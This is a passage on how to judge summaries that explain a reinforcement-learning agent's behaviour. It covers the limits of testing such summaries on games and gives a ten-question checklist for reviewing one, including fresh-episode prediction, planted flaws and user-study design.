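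The usual defence of testing on games is that the right answer is known. Researchers can set an agent's rewards, hide its ship or count its points, and then mark participants' answers. For an agent that recommends treatments, nobody may know its real priorities, so the answers couldn't be marked. This is a good reason to try methods on games first, but it doesn't show that a method that works on games will work elsewhere.

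Even in a game, the right answer can be uncertain. Towers and colleagues note that the agents in their study sometimes acted suboptimally for the goals they were trained on, so a participant who correctly inferred what such an agent was doing could still be marked wrong. Planting flaws in a realistic simulator and recruiting the summary's intended users would bring the test closer to real use while keeping a known answer.

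### A checklist for someone else's summary

A reader who can run the agent but has little time should start by comparing the summary with fresh episodes. A fuller review would cover these questions:

1. Which version of the agent does the summary describe, and do the starting states match the conditions in which people will use it?
2. How did the author choose the examples, and what share of ordinary episodes does each represent?
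3. How well does the summary predict actions in episodes that played no part in making it? Look for separate figures for rare situations and a comparison with guessing the most common action.
4. Do the stated shares hold in fresh runs?
5. Does a summary made from a new recording describe the same main behaviours?
6. Has the method exposed a planted flaw like the one the reader is worried about, without making a sound agent look faulty?
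7. If the author tested the summary on people, what did they have to do, and how often would guessing have been right? Check that every group saw the same number of examples in the same format.
8. Did the test measure accuracy, or only confidence and satisfaction?
9. Did the participants know about as much as the intended readers?
10. How rare a failure could the recording have missed, given its number of independent episodes?
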